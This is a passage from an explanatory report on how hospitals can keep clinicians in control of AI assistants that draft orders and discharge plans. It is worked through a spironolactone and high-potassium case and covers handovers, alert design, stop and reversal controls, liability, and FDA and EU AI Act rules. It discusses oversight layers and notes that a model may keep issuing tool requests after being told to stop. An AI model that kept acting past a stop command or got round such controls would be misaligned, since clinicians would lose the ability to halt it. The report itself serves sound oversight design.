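- a communication problem that might affect safety

Bedside nurses checked for these signs, and the charge nurse met with these nurses every four hours. If a nurse found a risk, the charge nurse and a senior resident (a doctor in specialist training) went to the bedside and made a plan. Three times a day, charge nurses from all the wards brought unsolved problems to a huddle of less than 30 minutes. An experienced paediatrician attended, with authority from the hospital's leaders to help fix the problems.

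The researchers counted late rescues, meaning transfers to intensive care in which the child needed a breathing tube, drugs to support the circulation or at least three rapid infusions of fluid before arrival or within an hour after it. These fell at first, then returned to their old level. The team investigated why and found that staff had spotted the danger in the vast majority of cases but hadn't fully dealt with it. Even for the sickest patients, plans contained phrases such as "continue to observe."

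A year into the project, the hospital began requiring plans that stated a change in treatment, the expected result, a deadline and whom to call if the result didn't come. Staff also had to explain the plan to the whole care team. Once these plans had spread, late rescues settled at 2.4 per 10,000 patient-days, down from 4.4 at the start. The gap between serious safety events, usually about 100 days, twice grew to more than 400.

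Late rescues are so rare that a single ward could not tell from its own numbers whether huddles were working. A full 20-bed ward would have about three a year at the old rate and two at the new one. The study followed one children's hospital over time, without a comparison group, and the hospital was running other safety work too. Brady and colleagues also didn't measure awareness itself, because the standard method involves pausing a simulation to question people, which isn't possible in a real emergency.

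A later programme in children's intensive care did try to measure it. *Assessment of a Situation Awareness Quality Improvement Intervention to Reduce Cardiac Arrests* reports that the proportion of high-risk patients about whom the team had shared awareness rose from 43% to 71%. Staff predicted 67% of deteriorations, up from 40%. The daily huddle took a median of 0.4 minutes per patient.

The most useful lesson from Cincinnati for an assistant's plan is that readers should be able to tell from its wording when to worry. They can't tell from "Monitor potassium" any more than from "continue to observe". "Repeat potassium at 13:00; if it is still above 5.0, the patient stays and the team calls cardiology" gives the next reader something specific to check.

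### Lessons from computerised ordering

Handovers and huddles add conversations, but software can make conversations less likely, as it did when hospitals moved from paper orders to computerised ones. In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues described the change at a 750-bed teaching hospital. They interviewed and shadowed staff, then surveyed 261 doctors in training, nearly 90% of those who regularly used the system. They identified 22 ways it made medication errors more likely.

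Some problems came from spreading a patient's information across separate screens. A doctor might need 20 screens to see all of one patient's medicines, and 72% said they were often unsure about drugs or doses because they couldn't see all the medicines together. Changing a dose and cancelling the old one were separate tasks, so a patient could end up on both doses. An assistant that collects the medicines on one page would be a real improvement.

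Other problems arose because warnings appeared in the wrong place. Doctors wrote orders on the computer, but the reminders to renew antibiotics were stickers on the paper chart. Over three months, 83% of the doctors saw an unintended gap in a patient's antibiotics. A hospital repeats this mistake if the assistant sends its warnings to an inbox while the physician signs on another screen.

The system also changed who checked what. Allergy warnings appeared only after a doctor placed the order, and doctors said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. Warnings about drug interactions appeared only on the pharmacy's computer, so a pharmacist who saw one had to phone the doctor, which took time and caused tension on both sides.

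Koppel and colleagues didn't count conversations before and after the hospital introduced the system, so their study can't show how many the software removed. It does show how much safety depended on the remaining conversations, since pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. At that rate, the hypothetical assistant that prepares 200 actions a day would lead to eight phone calls a day. If polished orders make pharmacists less inclined to call, the hospital loses a check that was never part of the software's design.

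These findings come from one hospital and an old system with mostly single-colour text screens. The survey asked about risks and near misses, not injured patients, and didn't compare the system with paper. The exact percentages don't apply to a modern record, but a new system can still split up information or move a check without anyone deciding that it should.

### A handover from the assistant

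The assistant should hand over to the physician as a colleague would at the end of a night shift. The table shows how a 07:15 handover might look, and its last column gives the closest evidence from handovers between people.

| Part | What the physician reads | Evidence between people |
|---|---|---|
| Condition now | Potassium high and kidney function worse at 07:10 | Illness severity, in I-PASS |
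| What changed | Potassium was 4.4, then 5.0 yesterday morning, and is now high. The discharge plan used the 5.0. | Partly the patient summary, in I-PASS |
| What was done | Drafted a discharge plan. Prepared a spironolactone order from the spring medicine list; unsigned, now on hold. | None |
| What is pending | Repeat blood test after discharge **not booked**. One unread cardiology letter mentions spironolactone. | Action list, in I-PASS |
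| What would change the plan | Repeat potassium at 13:00. If it is still above 5.0, the patient stays and the team calls cardiology. | Contingency plans, in I-PASS; deadlines, in Cincinnati |
| Read-back | The physician answers: "Why is spironolactone on hold?" | Synthesis by the receiver, in I-PASS |

Researchers have tested most of these parts in handovers between people, but only as pieces of larger programmes. Using them in handovers from an AI assistant to a physician is a proposal. "What was done" has no counterpart in I-PASS, whose action list covers work still to do. A handover from an assistant needs this part to prevent automation surprises, because the physician can't assume the assistant did what a colleague would have done overnight.

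The read-back is the hardest part of I-PASS to transfer to an AI assistant. In I-PASS it was spoken, and the person handing over could hear a misunderstanding and correct it. An assistant could compare a typed answer with the handover, but it might accept a confident wrong answer or reject a correct one in unfamiliar words. For one dangerous item, the physician could give the read-back to the nurse or pharmacist instead, so that a person can catch a misunderstanding. If the assistant asked for a read-back on every patient, physicians would come to do it without thinking.

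As on the good display, ordinary software should fill in what it can. The first row should give values and times rather than a verdict such as "stable," because the assistant has never seen the patient. In I-PASS, a clinician who had looked after the patient made that judgment.

Some hospitals are already building or buying handover tools. Byron Yount of the health system Mercy says in *AI NOW* (Wicklund, 2026) that Mercy has built agents that collect information from the current stay and earlier ones and "create the standard handoffs that are needed." University of Iowa Health Care has contracted for a tool that also flags missing information. These tools pass information between care teams, so they may not report what the software itself has done. Executives at the two health systems gave no results for patients.

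### When to interrupt

A handover at 07:15 is too late for some events and sooner than necessary for others. The hospital has to decide which events should interrupt someone, which can wait for a batch, and which belong only in the log. Woods and Sarter warn that feedback can come too often and too early, or too rarely and too late. They also point out that people are busiest when things go wrong, so software that demands attention then adds to their load.

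The deciding question is whether harm could happen before the responsible person would next look.

| Event | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A potassium result that needs treatment within the hour | Interrupt the responsible physician. If nobody answers within minutes, call a second person. |
| A new result contradicts a signed order that a nurse will carry out at 08:00 | Hold the dose and interrupt both the physician and the nurse |
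| A new result contradicts an unsigned order, and the patient needs no urgent treatment | Hold the order and put the reason at the top of the morning handover |
| The record rejects a blood test planned for after discharge | Add it to the morning batch, and don't let the plan go ahead without it |
| A search fails once and then works | Stay silent and log it |

Alarms with fixed thresholds miss slow changes within the normal range. By 02:00 the potassium had risen from 4.4 to 5.0, which was still normal, so such an alarm would not have sounded. Woods and Sarter suggest that feedback should increase gradually as automation approaches its limits, as a good co-pilot would mention growing difficulty before losing control. The morning batch could include the note "potassium rising" before the result becomes an emergency.

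Too many interruptions lead to alert fatigue. In the nursing editorial *Deciding with the machine*, Limongi (2026) imagines a nurse who receives a third sepsis alert in one night for patients who look stable, and dismisses it by reflex. In a second scene, a less experienced nurse delays reporting that a patient is getting worse because the system has flagged nothing. Reducing the number of alerts could help with the first problem but worsen the second, because staff may take silence as reassurance. A hospital that does this therefore has to tell staff what the assistant does not watch for.

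The intensive care programme had a number needed to alert of 16, so staff flagged about 16 patients for each one who deteriorated. That is tolerable in a huddle, where discussing 16 patients at 0.4 minutes each takes six to seven minutes. Making 16 phone calls during the night to share the same information would be much more disruptive.

Suppose one physician covers 60 patients for twelve hours, and the assistant sends two messages about each patient, interrupting the physician every six minutes on average. If only six of the 120 messages need action before morning, the physician will soon stop reading them carefully. Under a stricter rule, the assistant might send 12 messages, or about one an hour, including five of the six that need action. The hospital would then have to make sure that the one left out could safely wait.

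Hospitals often track the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. In this example, a perfect physician would dismiss 114 of the 120 messages, or 95%. A physician who acted on three important messages and three trivial ones would have the same rate but would have missed three patients who needed help. Like the approval rate, this figure means little on its own, so a hospital needs to check what happened to patients after a sample of dismissals. Limongi proposes letting nurses record disagreement with one click, which would make that sample far more informative.

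### Rechecking before acting

An alert works only if somebody responds, so the order itself also needs protection. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes software that works from old data as taking actions suited to "a patient who no longer exists." The remedy is to store with each risky order the facts that made it acceptable, and to recheck them at every later stage.

For spironolactone, those facts would include the potassium value, the kidney function and when each was measured. Ordinary software would compare them with the record when the physician opens the order, when they sign it, when the pharmacist dispenses the drug and when the nurse gives it. If any of the facts had changed for the worse, the software would put the order on hold and show the reason.

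Checking only the newest result can miss a test that is still in progress. Suppose a technician draws blood at 05:40 and the physician tries to sign an order at 07:05. The newest result is still yesterday's 5.0, so the order passes, and five minutes later the new result shows that it shouldn't have. The software also has to check for samples with pending results and hold the order until those results arrive. Many hospital patients have blood tests in the morning, so holding every order would delay treatment across the ward. The hold should apply only to drugs whose safety depends on the missing test.

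An expiry time is a useful backstop because some changes never appear as a number. If a specialist writes a new diagnosis in a note at 06:00, a check on potassium and kidney function won't detect it. The hospital could require the assistant to rebuild any discharge plan that is more than a few hours old or that predates the newest note.

Even a perfect recheck only compares the order with the record, which may be out of date. Nurses in the study by Koppel and colleagues said they delayed recording up to 60% of the medicines they gave, often until the end of the shift, because the software made recording so slow. Doctors who knew this asked the nurse when a patient had actually received a drug. Modern systems may do better, but an assistant that reads the record at 02:00 can still mistake a dose that hasn't been entered yet for one that wasn't given. If the drug is a potassium supplement,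 the assistant might propose a second dose. It should therefore write "not recorded as given" in its handover, so that someone thinks to ask.

### Everyone else who acts on the order

Suppose the physician signs the spironolactone order at 07:05, before the result is back. The pharmacist and the nurse then see an ordinary order with a physician's name on it. Neither has seen the approval screen with its two conflicting medicine lists. Each may assume somebody else has checked the order, as the doctors in Koppel's study did with allergies.

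The order could include a short note: "Prepared by the assistant from the spring medicine list. Potassium used: 5.0, yesterday morning. Hold if above 5.0." A nurse who knows about the 07:10 result would have a written reason to stop. Utah already lets pharmacists see when a renewal came from an AI system, but knowing which facts an order depends on is more useful than knowing where it came from.

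A simpler problem is that messages can go to the wrong person after a shift change. If the night physician approves part of the plan at 06:50 and leaves at 07:00, a warning at 07:10 has to reach the day physician. The assistant should send it to whoever is responsible for the patient then, which requires an up-to-date rota. The night physician should also mention the assistant's unfinished work in the spoken handover. Otherwise the day physician has to work out why the night physician's account differs from the assistant's.

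A ward that already holds huddles can use them to review each patient's current state between approvals. The charge nurse could bring a list of what the assistant did overnight and which orders are on hold. In *A Safety Huddle Intervention in In-Patient Surgical Units*, scores for monitoring the situation and for nurses' willingness to raise concerns improved over 12 weeks, but scores for a climate in which people speak up did not improve significantly. Nurses need to feel able to question an assistant's order even after a physician has approved it.

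Clinicians also have information that the assistant lacks. Two of the five warning signs in Cincinnati, a family's worry and a clinician's gut feeling, reach the record only if somebody types them in. The nurse may have noticed at 04:00 that the patient with heart failure had passed very little urine and seemed confused, and planned to mention it at the morning round. The assistant's handover should leave space for the nurse to add this before the physician reads it.

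## Keeping the power to refuse, stop and reverse

Suppose the physician signed the spironolactone order at 07:05 and first saw the high potassium at 07:50. They now know the order is wrong, but the patient is still in danger until somebody cancels it and the cancellation reaches everyone working from it.

### What makes authority real

To have authority over an AI assistant's actions, a physician has to know enough to see the problem, have time to act, have a control that works, and face no penalty for using it. A physician with enough time and a prominent "Cancel" button won't press it if the screen still shows yesterday's potassium result. One who has seen the new result may hesitate if refusing means a phone call, a written justification and a late discharge that counts against the ward.

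*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the power to intervene into parts. The person intervening needs permission, the right skills, willingness to act, awareness of the situation and coordination with anyone else who shares the job. The intervention also has to be feasible, which depends on how much effort it takes, how often people need it and what it costs. The paper uses "authority" for permission alone. Permission is the easiest part for a hospital to grant, since it may take only a setting in the record.

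### Refusing an action and stopping a run

A physician who spots the problem before signing should be able to remove spironolactone and keep the rest of the plan. If the screen offers only "accept plan" and "reject plan", refusing one drug means discarding everything prepared overnight. Some physicians will accept the plan, intending to correct the drug order later.

The rest of the record also has to reflect the refusal. The draft discharge summary still contains "spironolactone resumed", and a leaflet may explain how to take it. Ordinary software can mark every item that depends on the refused order. It should also store the refusal and the reason for it. Otherwise, the assistant may find the spring medicine list again the next night and propose the drug to a physician who doesn't know that a colleague refused it.

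Refusing can also do harm. A patient may need a drug the clinician refuses, and approving it the next day doesn't make up for the day they went without it.

A physician may need to stop an assistant partway through several actions. Suppose it is changing a diuretic dose, and the record handles the new order and the cancellation of the old one separately, as in Koppel's study. If the physician stops the assistant after it places the new order but before it cancels the old one, both doses stay active. Database engineers avoid this problem with transactions, which are groups of steps that either all take effect or all fail. The record can treat linked orders the same way, as long as every step happens inside the record.

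The stop control should work outside the model. Typing "stop" only adds text to the model's input, and the model may still generate another tool request. Ordinary software can cut off tool access for the assistant and its sub-agents at once. It should then list what the assistant finished, what it never started, and what it requested without getting an answer. A person has to check the unanswered requests, because they may still take effect in another company's application.

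Nurses and pharmacists also need to be able to stop the assistant, since they may notice a problem first. Anyone on the ward could stop it for one patient, but a named person who is on duty at night should be responsible for stopping it across the whole hospital.

A stop button is useless if the run finishes before anyone checks on it. In the heart-failure case, the run had ended hours before the new result arrived. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to oversee systems of several interacting agents in real time, and that these systems might need limits built in before anyone uses them.

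### Reversing actions and taking over by hand

Once an action is complete, the record can usually reverse its own entry, but not everything that followed from it.

| What the assistant did | What the record can reverse | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered a drug | The order | Any dose the patient has taken |
| Ordered a blood test | The order, until someone draws the blood | The blood draw, and any treatment based on the result |
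| Sent the patient a message | The message, if the patient hasn't opened it | Whatever the patient read and did because of it |
| Saved a note | The current text, with the old version kept on file | Copies in later notes, and decisions by people who read it |
| Sent a referral elsewhere | Nothing directly; the hospital can ask for its withdrawal | The patient's information in another organisation's system |

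When undoing an assistant's action leaves some of its effects in place, the clinician has to take a new action to address them. For example, a patient who has read "restart your spironolactone" needs a phone call, because deleting the message won't stop them from taking leftover tablets.

Undoing an action can also erase someone else's work. Suppose the assistant edits the medicine list at 02:00, a pharmacist corrects a dose at 09:00, and the physician undoes the assistant's changes at 10:00. If the software restores the old list, it erases the pharmacist's correction. The software should reverse only the assistant's edits and ask a person about any entry that someone has changed since.

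A physician who takes over by hand finishes the discharge without the assistant. The ordinary screens for orders and notes have to stay available, and the assistant must not be able to edit the plan while the physician works on it. Gaube and colleagues call this form of oversight "handover" and point out that it requires enough situation awareness to transfer control safely. The physician may have to go back to the chart before deciding, and the patient's condition can change in the meantime.

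Staff also need spare time to take over from the assistant. In the earlier example, the physician needs two hours to prepare the day's 60 actions by hand but has only the 45 minutes scheduled for review. If the assistant fails for a day, the physician is 75 minutes short. A hospital that has filled the saved time with extra appointments needs to decide in advance which work it will drop. Staff need to practise taking over, too.

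### Cancelling spironolactone after the pharmacy has acted

The order from 07:05 includes a first dose on the ward and two weeks of tablets to take home. The pharmacy fills it at 07:30, and by 07:50 the bag is on its way to the ward. When the physician cancels the order, its status changes to "discontinued", and the physician could reasonably think the problem is solved. There are still five things to deal with:

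1. **The pharmacy's copy.** The pharmacy may use separate software with its own copy of the order. The record has to send a cancellation there, and a pharmacist has to confirm it. If nobody confirms within a few minutes, someone should phone.
2. **The tablets.** The ward nurse has to find the bag and send it back, so the alert must reach that nurse. If the prescription went to a pharmacy outside the hospital, someone has to cancel it there before a relative collects it.
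3. **The documents.** The discharge summary, the printed medicine list and any letter to the family doctor still include spironolactone. Staff have to replace each one and tell anybody who has already read it.
4. **The patient.** If the nurse gave the first dose with the morning medicines, cancelling prevents only the later ones. The physician has to deal with the high potassium, repeat the blood test and probably delay the discharge, because spironolactone goes on working after the last tablet.
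5. **The next assistant.** The cancelled order is now the newest mention of spironolactone in the record, and another assistant could treat it as evidence of current treatment. The entry needs a reason: "Cancelled: potassium high at 07:10. Cardiologist stopped this drug in summer for the same problem."

Reversing an approval that took one click requires a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse. The record should name the person responsible for each step and show the cancellation as unfinished until every step is complete.

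### Responsibility without control

If the patient takes the tablets and is harmed, the record will show the physician's signature, but not that the approval screen displayed an old potassium result, unless the hospital kept a copy of that screen.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Gaube and colleagues cite her 2019 paper when they warn that people assigned to oversee AI can become scapegoats for its designers.

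In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) apply a similar argument to AI scribes, which draft notes from a recorded visit. Clinicians may have to answer for text they didn't fully produce, and are expected to notice omissions and small shifts in meaning that they can't see from the text alone. For example, a scribe could write that the doctor and patient agreed on a treatment they had only discussed. The clinician usually checks the note from memory after the visit, and perhaps after several similar visits.

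Preston and colleagues conclude that "formal responsibility should not be confused with effective oversight". They cite research from several industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a viable strategy against automation bias. If that is right, threatening clinicians with blame won't make them catch many more errors. Their article is a viewpoint without new data, and they acknowledge that clinicians' review can work in some circumstances.

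The opposing view is that an assistant is one more junior colleague, and that a signature has always meant answering for other people's work. A senior physician signs a trainee's notes and orders without repeating every examination, and the patient benefits from having one person who is clearly in charge. If physicians could blame the assistant whenever a plan went wrong, they would also have less reason to check the plan.

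Supervising an AI assistant is partly like supervising a trainee. In both cases, the supervisor has to decide what to delegate and check the dangerous decisions most closely. Both make enough errors that someone needs to check their work.

But the supervisor has far more control over a trainee. After a few weeks, the supervisor knows that this trainee is careful with medicines and weak on kidney disease, whereas a vendor can update the assistant overnight, and what the physician has learned about it may no longer hold. A trainee who is asked whether they read the cardiology letters can remember and admit that they didn't. A trainee has usually examined the patient, can refuse to do something that seems wrong, and has their own professional duties. Trainees also work at human speed, which limits how much one supervisor has to review. And a trainee can apply a correction to the next patient,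 while a physician who corrects the assistant's discharge plan usually can't change how the assistant works.

A hospital could divide responsibility for an assistant the way it is divided for laboratory results. Physicians rely on a potassium value without repeating the test, but the laboratory is responsible for the accuracy of its machines and runs its own quality checks. The physician is responsible for how they use the number. With an assistant, the vendor and the hospital would be responsible for whether it searches the record properly and shows current results, and the physician for the decision they make with what it shows.

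### Targets and defaults that punish refusal

Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Preston and colleagues expect a similar pressure with AI scribes, because hospitals introduce them to save time and may come to see slow review as a needless delay.

Suppose two physicians each receive 60 prepared actions. The first approves all of them in 45 minutes, or 80 an hour. The second takes 90 minutes, approves 57, or 38 an hour, and refuses three dangerous ones. A dashboard that counts completed actions will show the second physician as less than half as productive as the first. The dashboard should count a refusal as completed work, and the hospital should base the expected pace on how long proper review takes.

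Default settings can create the same pressure without a manager saying anything. If the screen opens with every item ticked, approving takes one click, while refusing may take three clicks and a typed reason. For a dangerous drug, the screen should start with nothing selected and make approving and refusing equally easy. The physician can pick a reason for refusing from a short list or add it later. If nobody answers, the order should expire without taking effect, and someone should get an alert if the patient might need the drug.

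A hospital can protect clinicians' right to refuse and still address bad refusals, since a physician who refuses everything can leave patients without treatment. It can review a sample of refusals and a sample of approvals in the same way, and use both to improve the assistant before judging any individual clinician.

### Writing down who oversees what

A physician who cancels the spironolactone order protects one patient, but the assistant may still restart drugs from old lists for other patients, and the physician probably can't change its settings. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate the work itself (the task layer) from at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight means dealing with single outputs, systemic oversight means looking for patterns and changing the system, and compliance oversight means enforcing rules and contracts.

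Their 2026 framework includes a template for describing each layer. A hospital writes down the overseers' tasks, skills, permissions and tools, and how they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. For the heart-failure case, part of it might look like this:

| Layer | Person | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Day physician | This patient's plan, newest results and unread letters | Refuse or cancel an order; stop the assistant for this patient |
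| Real-time | Pharmacist | The order and the facts it depends on | Hold the drug and call the physician |
| Systemic | Medication safety lead | All restarted drugs, refusals and near misses that month | Stop the assistant from preparing restarts across the hospital |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Incident reports, logs and the vendor's contract | Require a correction from the vendor or suspend the product |

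The template is useful mostly for finding gaps. The physician needs a quick way to report the bad restart to the medication safety lead, who needs permission to switch that function off without waiting for a committee to meet. When Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other, and the physician and the pharmacist could do the same.

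The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. The team tried the template on four examples, including insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but didn't measure whether it reduces harm. A completed template can list powers that nobody has time to use, so a hospital should include in it the hours set aside for each role.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the main federal document is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains which software for health professionals the agency regulates as a medical device. The guidance isn't binding, but it interprets a law that excludes software from that category if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with medical information. It must support a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also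 let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For software to pass the independent-review test, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers state who it is for, which data it uses, and how they built and tested it. The output should also give the facts about the patient, including any missing data. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of studies fails the test because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. The FDA therefore treats it as a device.

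The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revision moved the limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the independent-review test, because a professional in a hurry probably can't review the basis for a recommendation. Covington notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". According to the National Law Review, the FDA now also considers the level of automation when it applies the test.

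Several of the agency's examples resemble parts of the heart-failure case. Software that lists treatment options for heart failure, helps a professional assemble discharge papers, or flags low potassium when someone prescribes the heart drug digoxin can be exempt from device regulation if it meets all four criteria. Software that predicts a heart-failure hospitalisation from daily readings is a device. None of the examples covers an assistant that places orders itself.

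An order to restart spironolactone is harder to classify, because it proposes one specific treatment. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. That exception probably doesn't apply here, since leaving the drug off was also an option. A hospital should ask the vendor which of the assistant's functions it considers devices, and why.

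The test also relies heavily on the clinician. Software can avoid device regulation partly because a professional can check its recommendations, but the FDA looks at what the software is intended to let that person do. The agency doesn't set a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch, and it suggests usability testing only in some cases. The test also doesn't cover a hospital's staffing. A clinician whose schedule allows 45 seconds for a non-urgent decision faces the same lack of time that worries the FDA in an emergency.

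### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about control. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
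- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last two items match the controls for refusing, reversing and stopping. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, the hospital must suspend its use and report the problem.

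These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The law firm CMS includes medical devices in the later group. The amendments also reduce some requirements for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*), so a hospital should check which duties remain for its product.

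Guides published before July can have the wrong deadline. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, published in June, still give August 2026. Their advice on classification is still useful. They expect many diagnostic and decision-support tools to count as high-risk but put appointment scheduling in the lowest category, and one assistant may do both. They also cite an EU survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act, which suggests that hospitals will need the extra time.

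Neither article sets a minimum review time or detection rate. Being "aware of automation bias" is a particularly weak standard, since even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's first trial did worse with flawed advice. Gaube and colleagues say regulators will find it difficult to turn such requirements into testable criteria.

### State laws that require a clinician's review

Congress has not passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare, but many states have, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The clearest example for a hospital is Texas Senate Bill 1188. Practitioners may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's record if they stay within the scope of their licence, no other law forbids that use, and they review all records created with AI to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. They must also tell the patient they are using AI.

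Illinois has a narrower rule that lets AI recommend a therapy treatment plan only if a licensed provider signs off on it first, PYMNTS reports.

Other state laws with similar wording concern insurers. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* describes a Georgia law, in force from January 2027, that requires a licensed provider to review and approve any decision against coverage. Since July 2026, Iowa has prohibited insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying or delaying a request. These laws protect patients from automated denials, but they don't govern an assistant that restarts a drug.

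The Texas law requires review, but a signature doesn't show how thorough the review was. Clinicians may find out whether a five-second look meets the Medical Board's standards only after something goes wrong. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* reports that violations can lead to fines and that repeat offenders can lose their licences. Clinicians face these penalties even though the hospital usually decides how much time they have, which comes close to Elish's crumple zone.

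State rules could also change quickly. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* reports that more than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to President Trump in March 2026, urging his administration to stop trying to block state AI laws.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

Neither the FDA guidance nor the two AI Act articles determine who compensates an injured patient. Dennstädt and colleagues explain that breaches of the AI Act's high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But these fines don't divide the cost of an injury between the physician, the hospital and the vendor.

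The American Medical Association's proposal for dividing accountability isn't binding. Preston and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues both warn that the clinician may be blamed, but neither group counts how often this has happened. Their warnings make the risk plausible, but can't be used to predict what a court would decide about a particular order.

A hospital can settle some questions of liability before anyone gets hurt. Its contract with the vendor can specify who pays if the assistant fails to retrieve a result that was in the record. The hospital can also ask its insurer whether the policy covers orders that an assistant prepared, and tell clinicians the answer in writing.

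What the clinician could see will matter in any dispute, so the record for each risky order should include a copy of the approval screen as it was at signing, the version of the assistant, the documents it opened and any later attempt to cancel. Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but a patient may make a claim years later, so the hospital should keep these records for as long as it keeps the rest of the chart.

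## Testing awareness before launch and over months of use

A saved copy of the approval screen shows what the physician could have seen, but not what they took in. To find that out, a hospital has to ask clinicians about the patient or check whether they catch a known mistake. It can do both in a simulation before the assistant prepares anything for a real patient. The hospital then has to repeat the tests, because staff may lose skills and the vendor may change the software.

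### Pausing a simulation to ask about the patient

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures her three levels of awareness. A clinician works on a realistic case in a simulator. The organiser pauses the simulation at a moment the clinician can't predict, hides the screens and asks short questions about the patient. The organiser marks the answers against what was true in the simulation when it was paused.

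Hospitals already use this method, called a freeze probe, to study emergency teams. In the randomised study *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, intensive care teams answered 13 questions roughly five minutes into one simulated case and 26 over two pauses in another. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, Endsley wants each question to be clear, to cover something the person needs to know, and to have an answer that is plainly right or wrong.

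In the heart-failure case, the physician would open the discharge plan at a simulated 07:15, and the screens would go blank a few minutes later.

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is the newest potassium result higher than, lower than or the same as the one before it? | Higher |
| Comprehension | Is any medicine in the discharge plan unsafe for this patient today, and if so, why? | Spironolactone, because potassium is already high and the kidneys are clearing less of it |
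| Projection | If the patient goes home on this plan, what will probably happen to the potassium over the next week? | It will keep rising |

Designers can use the pattern of wrong answers to improve the screen. If most physicians miss the perception question, the screen probably isn't showing the new result clearly enough. If they know the potassium is high but don't name spironolactone, the result and the order may need to be side by side.

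The questions can also reveal what is being tested. A physician who has just been asked about potassium will look for it in the next case, so each person should see the spironolactone case only once. The organiser should also ask about other things, such as the patient's weight or allergies, and include cases where all the medicines are safe.

A score of 70% on an awareness test means little without a comparison, because physicians might also score 70% after writing the plan themselves. The same physicians should review the assistant's plans in half the cases and write the plans themselves in the other half, in random order. If they know less about the patients whose plans they only reviewed, the assistant is reducing their awareness.

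### How well the measures work

Hospitals can also measure awareness by asking clinicians questions while they work, having them rate their own awareness, or tracking their eyes. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies from healthcare, aviation, driving and other fields.

| Method | Evidence that it measures awareness | Main drawback |
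|---|---|---|
| Freeze probes (SAGAT) | Detected an expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies | Needs a simulation and new questions for each case |
| Questions during work (the Situation Present Assessment Method, SPAM) | Detected an expected difference in 64% of studies | Harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies |
| Self-ratings | Mostly no significant correlation with either kind of question | May reflect confidence and workload instead |
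| Eye tracking | Correlated with freeze-probe scores in 4 of 10 studies | Records where people look, not what they understand |

The figure for freeze probes rises to 94% in the 64 studies that used the method as intended. This is the share of studies that found a difference their researchers expected, so it depends on those expectations being right. Endsley also wrote the main review comparing her own method with SPAM, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

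SPAM suits a ward better in one respect, because the screens stay on, as they would in real work. An actor playing a nurse could phone and ask, "Is this patient all right to go home on these tablets?" The organiser records the answer and how long it took. A slow correct answer suggests that the physician had to look up the facts. But physicians can postpone the question until they are less busy, which hides the moments when their awareness is worst.

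Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt anyone's work, but people who finish a task successfully tend to rate their awareness highly even if they knew little. For example, a physician who approves a discharge plan without trouble may feel well informed because she saw nothing on the screen to make her doubt it.

In *Towards Modeling Situational Awareness Through Visual Attention in Clinical Simulations*, Gao, Das and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 clinicians during virtual-reality cardiac arrests and measured how often each person's gaze returned to the same object. They describe a high rate as a sign of tunnel vision, but they interpreted team leaders' repeated looks at the vital-signs monitor late in the emergency as good supervision. Either interpretation could be right, and gaze data alone can't settle which. Eye tracking can still show that a physician never looked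 at the 07:10 result.

Some critics object to the idea of situation awareness. One, quoted by Moens and colleagues, calls it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others argue that awareness belongs to a whole team and its tools rather than to one person. On a ward, the pharmacist may know about the potassium when the physician doesn't. So the organiser can ask the physician, the pharmacist and the nurse the same questions, and check whether somebody with the power to stop the order knew about the danger.

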